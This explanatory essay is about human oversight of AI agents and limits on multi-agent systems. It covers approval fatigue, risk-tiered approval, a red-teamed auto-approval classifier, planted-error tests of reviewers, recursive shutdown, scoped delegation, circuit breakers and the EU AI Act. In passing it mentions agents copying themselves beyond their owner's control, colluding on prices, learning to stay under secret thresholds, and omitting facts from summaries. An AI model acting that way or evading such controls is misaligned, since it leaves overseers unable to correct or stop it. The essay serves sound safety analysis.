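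Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They think poor oversight could also make the agents worse, because developers often train and evaluate systems using signs of user approval. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training may favour agents that write such summaries, and approving without thinking becomes easier still. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as success whether or not anybody checked the work.

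Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. They reply that search engines only return pages to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise a series of actions as they happen. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to it.

Some parts of their argument are better supported than others. There is good evidence that people approve requests by habit and rely too much on automated advice. The evidence of skill loss is mostly about people who use AI to do a task, such as the doctors in Poland, and some of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from personal accounts or early findings on brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop through training is a reasonable prediction, but researchers have not yet measured it.

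### Asking only about what matters

If people can't review every action, the simplest remedy is to ask them to review fewer. Under *risk-tiered approval*, an automatic policy approves low-risk, reversible actions, and a person reviews those that are irreversible, unusual or costly.

When Anthropic analysed almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the shop's agents were similar and only irreversible actions needed approval, a reviewer would have to check about ten of their 1,200 actions an hour. One reviewer could spend five minutes on each, ten times as long as before.

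The real share might be higher in a shop or a home. Nearly half of the actions Anthropic examined were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version, but a shop has no similar way to get back a chair that a customer has driven home. Also, a language model made the classifications, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check them all against the underlying data.

Risk tiers also apply to each action separately. Every discount on the chairs was small and reversible, so none would have reached the reviewer. Tiers are therefore better at catching one disastrous command than a loss that builds up over three months.

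Auto mode is a version of this remedy in which software allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, helped Anthropic attack the system and then strengthen it, which lowered its miss rate on the test attacks from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems their customers depend on.

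Weaker evidence from ordinary use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

People may also pay more attention to large decisions than to small ones. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of its individual requests. Taste may explain some of the difference, since developers can reasonably disagree about a plan but seldom about listing the files in a folder. Still, the difference fits a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that agents should finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. A weekly summary of each product's discounts, orders and profit would have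 shown the shop's manager the problem with the chairs much sooner than 1,200 separate requests an hour.

Another way to hold a reviewer's attention is to have her write down her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that its answer doesn't anchor hers. But Mitchell and colleagues note early research suggesting that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and a company that sells convenience has little reason to add steps that annoy its customers.

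### Checking the reviewers

A firm can test whether its reviewers notice mistakes by planting some, as Anthropic did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals with important errors, which the system intercepts before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If approval is only a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows.

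Planted errors also give an idea of how many real ones get through. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 30 planted errors, or 40%, and finds six real errors in the same month. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the number that reached her was roughly

6 ÷ 0.4 = 15

She therefore missed about nine. If the planted mistakes are easier to recognise than real ones, she will have missed more.

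Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the firm would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Anthropic's experiment supports a limit, because testers did much worse after 50 requests. But they caught only about 17% even at the beginning, so a light workload isn't enough.

Reviewers may not welcome any of this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that a manager could later use the records to judge staff. Once a reviewer's score affects her pay, she also has a reason to improve the score without improving her reviews. For example, if she knows that her firm counts rejections, she can reject a few harmless proposals every day.

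Planting a bad command tests whether reviewers notice it, but not whether they would notice two reasonable agents driving each other's behaviour. To test that, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the records of completed work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why it happened and where somebody could have intervened. The shop could include records from a month when discounts and orders were driving each other, and see which reviewers notice.

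### Showing people the joint effect

Reid and colleagues also recommend mapping how information flows between agents. For the shop, the map would clearly show a loop in which discounts affect sales, sales affect orders, orders affect stock, and stock affects discounts. It wouldn't show whether the loop is harmful, since the same loop would be useful for a product the shop sells at a profit.

There is little direct evidence that such maps help supervisors. The closest evidence is that a map of devices and sensors helped a language model find conflicts between home-automation rules. A map has to include connections other than the agents' messages. The pricing and purchasing agents never wrote to each other, so a map of messages alone would have shown no connection between them.

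A household needs something simpler. At four on the Thursday afternoon, the owner's phone might have shown her this:

> Because your meeting moved, the heating will start at 7.30 pm instead of 6. The car will charge first. Groceries will arrive after 9. Do you want to change any of this?

The message describes what will happen in the house without mentioning which product controls what. It arrives in time for her to act, which matters on the evening when her father is staying. To avoid another kind of approval fatigue, it should appear only when the evening differs noticeably from usual.

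Such a summary is a design idea and would need testing on residents before anyone assumed it works. A good test would show some people the summary and others the rules, then ask both groups what the house will do if a guest arrives at six. People did so badly in the door-lock study that even an imperfect summary could be an improvement.

If a language model writes the summary, it may leave out something she needed to know. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regularly comparing agents' accounts of their work with the raw logs. In the household, that would require the four companies to share their logs.

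### Stopping and undoing

Reid and colleagues say that reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, pause a whole process, withdraw an agent's access to its tools, reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect and switch to manual operation. An employee who can approve or reject requests but must ask two managers before pausing anything doesn't have that authority.

Stopping a group of agents can be hard because an agent may have started others. If a manager shuts down a lead agent, the agents it started can keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shutdown signal pass automatically from each agent to every agent it started.

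A supervisor also needs time to understand what is happening. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* distinguishes the time a person takes to acknowledge an alert from the time she takes to be competently in control. If the shop's manager sees an alert at once but needs 20 minutes to understand it, her 40 agents will take another 400 actions in the meantime. Pausing them immediately would prevent those actions but might leave customers with half-finished orders. The shop should therefore practise a pause before it needs one.

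Supervisors can undo even less. The manager can put the price of the chairs back up in a second and perhaps cancel an order that hasn't shipped, but she can't recover the money lost on chairs already sold below cost.

A supervisor will hesitate to stop the agents if stopping them costs her a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents shouldn't benefit from approving their output, and that firms should remove targets that reward volume over scrutiny. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks, so that one person doesn't spend all day approving requests.

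Reid and colleagues would reserve some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. The shop's buyer might choose the stock for one product range without the agents' help, which would keep her in practice and give the shop something to compare the agents' decisions with. This follows sensibly from Bainbridge's argument, but the evidence that people lose skills is better than the evidence about how much practice would preserve them.

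### How much autonomy to allow

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building the most autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program runs next. At higher levels, agents choose which tools to use and when, and at the highest they write and run new code. The researchers call a system "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, which could let it override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

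A common objection to constant approval is that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. The robotics company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight so that its engineers have finished work to review in the morning. An agent that stopped at 1 am to ask permission would sit idle for most of the night. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopt it may be more productive anyway. The evidence on attention strengthens the objection, because a user who approves by reflex loses time and gains little safety.

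These positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 paper opposes agents that can exceed their limits, but an agent can work all night without asking anyone and still stay inside the limits its owner has set. The paper's case for keeping limits is convincing, but it doesn't follow that a person should approve each step. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. One way to set such bounds is a sandbox, which isolates an agent from whatever it could damage, though according to Anthropic somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

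Ranking systems by autonomy, however, does little to help the household. The heating controller and the car charger would rank at or near the bottom, because they follow fixed rules and no model decides anything. The owner still did not notice what they were doing together, and even an effective ban on fully autonomous agents could leave that behaviour unchanged.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Overseers must be able to:

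- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unusually
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

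These sensible requirements cover much of what Bainbridge and later researchers found lacking. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could train its staff about automation bias and install a stop button, and its reviewers might still miss most dangerous actions. Green's test would be stricter because it requires evidence that the oversight works. The article also applies to each high-risk system separately, so two systems could both comply and still cause harm when they interact.

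Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

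The household's four services almost certainly fall outside Article 14. The heating controller and the charger only follow rules that people wrote, and the Act doesn't generally treat such software as AI. The grocery agent and the calendar assistant use AI, but ordering food and arranging meetings aren't on the high-risk list. Setting the price of petrol or garden chairs, reordering stock and writing ordinary software aren't on it either. Borderline cases include AI that is a safety component in running the electricity supply or in a gas appliance that needs independent certification. Ten thousand ordinary car chargers that start at midnight wouldn't fall under Article 14 merely because of their combined effect on the grid.

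The classification depends on what a system is for, so it could change if the owner found a new use for one of her services. If she ran a small business and had the calendar assistant rank job applicants before arranging interviews, Article 14 could apply to the ranking, but it still wouldn't cover how the assistant's calendar entries delay the heating.

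## Limits on what agents can do together

The garden-furniture shop could have avoided its losses with a rule against reordering discounted products. Software can enforce that rule on every order without anyone reading a log. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the manager would probably have thought of it only after losing money on chairs. Most of the limits that engineers propose are therefore more general, restricting what agents can pass on, spend or start, whatever their task.

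### Fixed formats for handoffs

When one agent hands work to another in free text, the second may fill the gaps with guesses. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary, but the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form instead of a summary, the field for the departure airport would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

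Misunderstandings like this are common. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, miscoordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues rank fixed formats among the most worthwhile technical investments. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how many failures fixed formats would have prevented.

A completed form can also be wrong. The file that misled the agents in the AI Village was empty despite its convincing name. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports experiments on groups of agents, including the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Whether an agent chose the wrong answer depended mostly on whether it had contact with the original evidence when it decided. The paper therefore recommends sending the original material along with another agent's conclusion. This gives each agent more to read and spreads private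 data to agents that needed only the conclusion.

### One purchase, three agents

An agent that lacks permission to do something can ask another agent that has permission. Language-model agents tend to agree, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The usual remedy is *scoped delegation*, in which an agent can pass on only those of its own permissions that the task requires.

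Suppose the household's owner is giving her father a birthday lunch on Saturday. She lets a planning agent spend £200. It delegates the food and drink to a catering agent, which delegates the wine to a wine agent.

| | Planning agent | Catering agent | Wine agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £200 | £120 | £40 |
| Lent to the next agent | £120 | £40 | Nothing |
| Left to spend itself | £80 | £80 | £40 |
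| May buy | Food, drink, flowers | Food, drink | Drink |
| Further levels of agents allowed | Two | One | None |
| Permission ends | Saturday noon | Friday 6 pm | Thursday 8 pm |

The amounts left to spend add up to £200, so the three agents can't exceed the owner's limit however they behave. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) writes the rules for such a chain in symbols. For a parent *p* and a child *c*:

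permissions(c) ⊆ permissions(p)

budget(c) ≤ remaining budget(p)

end date(c) ≤ end date(p)

If a parent agent has several child agents at once, their combined budgets must fit within what the parent has left. An agent that needs more has to get a new grant from somebody entitled to give it. If the wine agent finds a good case for £45, it can't buy the case, even though the planning agent has £80 to spare.

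Software outside the agents has to enforce these rules, because an agent could misread its own limits. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), a lead agent is allowed to summarise a confidential contract for the user. It starts a formatting agent and tries to give it permission to send data to an outside web address. The system refuses before the new agent receives any work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also limits things other than money, such as the number of irreversible actions in the whole chain. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol that allows five levels of agents by default, requests for review always go to the human principal, so a parent agent can't approve its own sub-agent's request.

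Budgets are harder to enforce than permissions, because spending uses them up. Suppose the catering agent starts a wine agent with £40 and a cake agent with £90 at the same instant. If both requests check the £120 balance before either deducts from it, both succeed, and the catering agent has promised £130. The same kind of timing conflict emptied Amazon's database record. To prevent it, the system has to check and deduct in a single step, so that whichever request comes second fails.

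Some schemes don't keep a running balance. *AIP* (2026) describes signed permission tokens, each with a spending ceiling, and leaves other software to add up the total. If the wine agent used a £40 token for three orders of £34, each order would be under the ceiling, but together they would cost £102. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that narrowing permissions also doesn't settle who owns the money after a crash. If the wine agent pays and then loses its connection, the catering agent doesn't know whether the £34 has been spent. It can start a replacement agent and risk buying the wine twice, or wait and leave £40 idle.

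These are mostly proposals and prototypes, and they offer proof that the rules hold inside a given system. The guarantees can have surprising exceptions. *L3M* (2026) shows that in its own system, an agent one level below the first can exceed what the first agent was granted. This happens because a child also gets access to its parent's own branches of code, which aren't in the parent's list of grants. The paper therefore proves a weaker guarantee than the obvious one, which is that no agent can exceed the first agent's grants.

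### When the owner changes her mind

At two o'clock on Thursday, the owner learns that her father can't drink alcohol with his new tablets, so she withdraws permission to buy it. The agent buying the wine last checked its permission at noon and is about to pay.

An agent that doesn't recheck its authority can act on permission that has since changed. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The negotiation takes several days, but the agent checks its authority only on the first, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

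If the wine agent has to check its permission when it pays, the purchase fails. The £40 goes back to the catering agent, which can spend it on food. The catering agent must also lose its permission to buy drink, or it could start another wine agent.

A check at the moment of payment requires a connection, and a disconnected agent may not find out that its permission has been revoked. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore records how long a revocation may take to arrive, and makes high-risk permissions expire quickly. If each permission lasts ten minutes and the owner last renews the planning agent's at 2:00, it expires at 2:10. Just before then, the planning agent could renew the catering agent's permission until about 2:20, and the catering agent could later renew the wine agent's until about 2:30. Under the third rule above, no permission can outlast the one it came from, so all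 three would expire by 2:10.

Expiry dates stop agents without anyone having to find them, which makes them a useful backup for *recursive shutdown*, where a stop signal passes from each agent to those it started. The signal can fail to arrive if a parent agent has crashed or its list of sub-agents is incomplete. A cap on how many agents can run at once limits the damage from any that keep running. None of these measures works reliably against an agent that can copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control, a risk that Reid and colleagues place at the edge of what an organisation using agents can manage.

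Short-lived permissions also make every system that uses them depend on the service that renews them. Amazon's 2025 outage lasted hours longer because leases on working machines expired while the database required for renewal was down.

### Knowing whose agent it is

Permissions and caps are of little use if nobody knows which agent belongs to whom. If all four household services log in with the owner's password, the calendar will record a meeting moved by one of them as moved by her. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identity, tied to a named person or organisation that answers for it. The technology for this already exists for agents working within a single company.

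Among strangers, an identity also has to be hard to duplicate. Otherwise one agent can carry out a *Sybil attack*, in which it registers under a hundred names, writes itself good reviews and starts again under a new name when it gets a bad one. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how many independent opinions there are, though the ratio isn't proof of manipulation, since people may have good reasons to run many agents.

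A reliable identity helps an investigator find the people responsible and gives them a reason to be careful. It does nothing to stop coordination between agents whose owners are already known, such as those used by the garden shop and by petrol stations.

### Caps and circuit breakers

A cap limits how much an agent can do, while a *circuit breaker* halts or slows activity when it crosses a set threshold. Both address runaway feedback and the overuse of shared resources, even when the cause of the growth in activity is unknown.

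Caps work best when whoever runs the shared resource imposes them on everyone, because a company that tells only its own agents to hold back leaves more for its competitors. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language-model agents shared resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have sustained it.

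A circuit breaker depends heavily on what it measures. The price of *The Making of a Fly* rose by about 27% a day. A breaker that stopped any listing whose price rose by more than half in a day would never have tripped, and the book would still have reached $23 million. A ceiling at ten times the starting price would have stopped it on the tenth day, because

1.2684¹⁰ ≈ 10.8

Reid and colleagues concede that thresholds are hard to set. They recommend keeping some of them secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. This secrecy also makes planning harder for honest firms, which won't know some of the limits that apply to them.

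The best-known precedent is the five-second trading pause in 2010, though its effect remains disputed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a more drastic measure for agents, in which the system would immediately cancel an agent's permissions along the whole chain if its reputation score dropped suddenly. This would stop a compromised agent quickly, but a competitor could presumably trigger the cancellation with a burst of false complaints.

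Delays are a milder option. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase. Without one, they imagine, shopping agents could all switch to the cheapest insurer, which might then raise its price in response, making them all switch again. The delays would have to vary, as they do for British car chargers, because an identical delay for everyone would only postpone the rush.

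### Why safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole

Suppose one of the household's agents has the code for the side gate but can't contact anyone outside, and another writes notes to delivery drivers but doesn't have the code. Neither can give the code to a stranger on its own, but together they can if the first puts it in the calendar and the second copies calendar notes into its messages.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses an example with two abilities to prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If a forbidden result needs both *a* and *b*, an agent with only *a* and an agent with only *b* are each safe, but the pair is not. The paper also shows that a map that links abilities only one to one can't represent the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by constructing pairs of programs that send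 each other numbers. Each program is safe on every input, but the two are unsafe when they run together.

These proofs show that safe agents aren't guaranteed to form a safe group. They don't establish how often the group is unsafe, and most pairs may well be harmless. Engineers can design some properties to carry over from individual agents to the group. For example, three agents that each stay within a reserved share of the birthday budget can't overspend it together. Scoped delegation wouldn't protect the gate code, though, because each agent uses only permissions it properly holds.

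*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* concludes from its experiments that a system is about as safe as its least safe member. That is a better guide than the members' average safety, but it's still too optimistic in cases like this one, where neither household agent is weak.

### Testing the whole system

The alternative is to test the agents together. For the garden shop, engineers would start with its two agents and a single product. If prices and stock stayed reasonable over several simulated months, they would add a third agent, then more products. If a problem appeared, they would know what they had changed last.

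Engineers need to check that a failure in a group of agents was caused by their interaction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in groups of language-model agents, warns that people can mistakenly attribute any failure in a group to the group as a whole. Engineers can test this by giving one agent the same messages with the others absent. If it makes the same mistake, that agent is at least partly at fault.

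The next step is to introduce faults deliberately. Reid and colleagues suggest delaying replies, corrupting messages, removing sub-agents, making tools contradict each other and disrupting outside services. Engineers then see whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

Language-model agents can behave differently each time, so one run proves little. If a combination goes wrong in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 runs all look fine is

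0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With five agents and six kinds of fault, there are 30 ways to introduce a single fault, so testing each one 59 times takes 1,770 runs. Testing the 435 ways to introduce two faults at once would take another 25,665. A firm can do that many runs of a short task, but probably not of several simulated months of trading.

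Nobody will read all those records, so another language model often grades them. That model may have the same blind spots as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Test results also go out of date. A booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of other agents may be competing with dozens six months later. Tests can reveal a harmful capability but can't rule one out, especially if another company built some of the agents and has a reason to hide what they can do.

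### Who can apply which limit

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, distinguish three settings by the rules that all the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on shared rules or accept those of a marketplace. In the third, the agents meet on the open internet, where no authority covers them all.

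| Safeguard | One organisation | Several under shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats | It chooses the format | The rules define the fields and their meanings | Works between agents that adopt the same standard |
| Scoped delegation | Covers the whole chain | Each firm covers its own agents, with checks at the boundary | Covers a firm's own agents |
| Identity | The company's login system | A shared registry | Voluntary credentials, with no widely trusted issuer |
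| Caps and circuit breakers | Apply to every agent | The marketplace can limit or suspend anyone | A firm can limit its own agents, but nobody can halt the rest |
| Shutdown | Reaches every sub-agent it can track | Each firm stops its own | Can't reach copies elsewhere |
| Whole-system tests | Runs a copy of everything | Joint exercises | Tests against simulated strangers |

The garden shop is in the first setting and could apply everything in that column. A firm in the third setting can limit what its agents do and treat every counterparty as untrusted. It can also adopt voluntary standards, but these protect it only when it deals with others that have adopted them.

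The invented household doesn't fit neatly into any of the settings. The owner has authority over all four services but can't see their logs, and no common rules bind the companies. For anything the services do together, her position is close to the third setting, although none of them is a stranger to her. The framework covers part of her situation, such as her grocery agent's dealings with the supermarket, because an organisation governs the supermarket's side. It leaves to later work the interactions between consumers' agents, such as her calendar assistant arranging dinner with a friend's.

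She could move towards the first setting by buying everything from one company, or towards the second by choosing products that connect to the same home platform, if the platform's owner required them to share a log and a stop button. Either way, one company would gain a good deal of power over her house.

### Testing across companies

SIPRI argued in 2025 that AI laboratories needed neutral test environments where models from different developers could interact, because no framework required or enabled such tests. It suggested that the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could coordinate them. Schneier on Security proposed that developers publish the results, much as they publish a description of each new model. Governments might have to require it, since companies may not want to share data with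 competitors.

By August 2026 this was still largely a plan. Reid and colleagues mention several efforts to build shared test environments, but list the problem as open.

Companies have moved faster where they have something to sell. Visa announced on 18 November that it was extending its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and payment providers, with more than 140 participants. Over 100 card issuers in ten Asia-Pacific markets had joined the first phase since April, according to The Paypers' *Visa expands Agentic Ready to acceptance in APAC*. Participants test whether their systems recognise a trusted agent and can take it through checkout, payment and after-sales service. These tests are useful, but they cover one transaction at a time, so they wouldn't show what happens when 100,000 agents change insurer on the same morning.

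### Registries and payment standards

Schneier on Security also suggested a universal ID for agents, similar to the IP addresses of computers. An IP address doesn't identify who is responsible for a computer, so an agent's ID would also need a reliable link to its principal. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for this mature, but the open internet lacks an issuer that everyone trusts. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by providing free certificates for secure connections. Withdrawing an agent's credential is even harder, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it.

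Payments are further ahead, perhaps because banks already know who their customers are. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, it lets a business issue credentials to its agents and set spending limits that apply at the point of payment, so an agent can't overspend even if its own record of the budget is wrong. A pilot in Singapore has tested this. Separately, an agent bought a cup of coffee in a live purchase, and the system kept a record of what the customer had authorised. The pilot and the purchase show that the method works, but not how well it would work with large numbers of agents or against a determined thief.

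Agentic commerce has no single standard. PYMNTS reported in August that Visa and Mastercard had joined an alliance formed by Rain, a stablecoin payments company (*Visa and Mastercard Join Rain’s Agentic Commerce Coalition*, 2026). In September, McConvey described an effort by Ant International, Visa and Mastercard to make competing protocols work together (*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one standard to win, because probably none will. Mastercard's chief executive calls the current arrangements a patchwork, according to The Paypers.

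A payment standard could enforce the £40 limit on wine for the birthday lunch wherever the agent shops. It would not restrict the heating or the car charger, because neither involves the agent making a payment.

### What the limits cost

Every limit has a downside for people who would have been fine without it. A cooling-off period gives the owner time to cancel the wine, but she may lose the last delivery slot while the order waits. A fixed form has no field for the supermarket's offer to send her groceries in a neighbour's van. Each check at payment adds a little time, and firms that skip the checks will look faster and cheaper until something goes wrong.

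Monitoring for joint behaviour means collecting data about everyone. Somebody has to record which agents are switching insurer in order to notice that thousands are doing it together. If each identity leads back to a person, that record is also a list of what people buy. Reid and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which an agent proves a single fact, such as having enough money, without revealing the balance. Somebody may still learn that the agent's user was shopping for insurance.

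Whoever runs a registry can refuse to list a competitor's agents, or charge for listing them. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) says the most valuable position in business payments is moving to those who decide what software may do. The Paypers reports that Mastercard has told analysts it sees room to charge for new uses of its agent tokens. Amazon kept Meta's Muse out of its shop without a registry. Several competing registries would leave each operator with less power, but they would also make it easier for an agent banned from one to reappear in another.

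How strict these limits should be depends on what could go wrong. A compulsory delay makes sense for large numbers of agents trading electricity or insurance, but it would be excessive for a heat pump and a car charger that occasionally take turns in an order nobody chose.

### Does the law look at the wrong thing?

The essay in Social Europe argues that the EU's AI Act examines individual models when the danger lies in how they interact. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks and reduce the systemic risks they pose. But neither these requirements nor the Act's rules for high-risk systems oblige anyone to find out what happens when two compliant systems interact.

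The criticism needs some qualification because interaction isn't entirely absent. The code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems among the tendencies they should consider. However, a developer can test only against systems it has access to.

Rules for single products can also prevent joint problems. Britain's charger regulations require a random delay in each charger so that many chargers do not act at the same moment. Such rules work when officials already understand the mechanism and each product can comply without information about the others. Synchronised chargers meet both conditions, but no comparable rule for a single pricing program would stop it from learning to keep prices high with a neighbour's program.

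Bank regulation, the model Social Europe has in mind, had an easier starting point because supervisors knew which institutions to look at and could demand their records. There is no complete register of agents on the open internet, and they have no common supervisor. Reid and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether an operator who halted a spreading failure would be legally protected from those whose business the halt interrupted.
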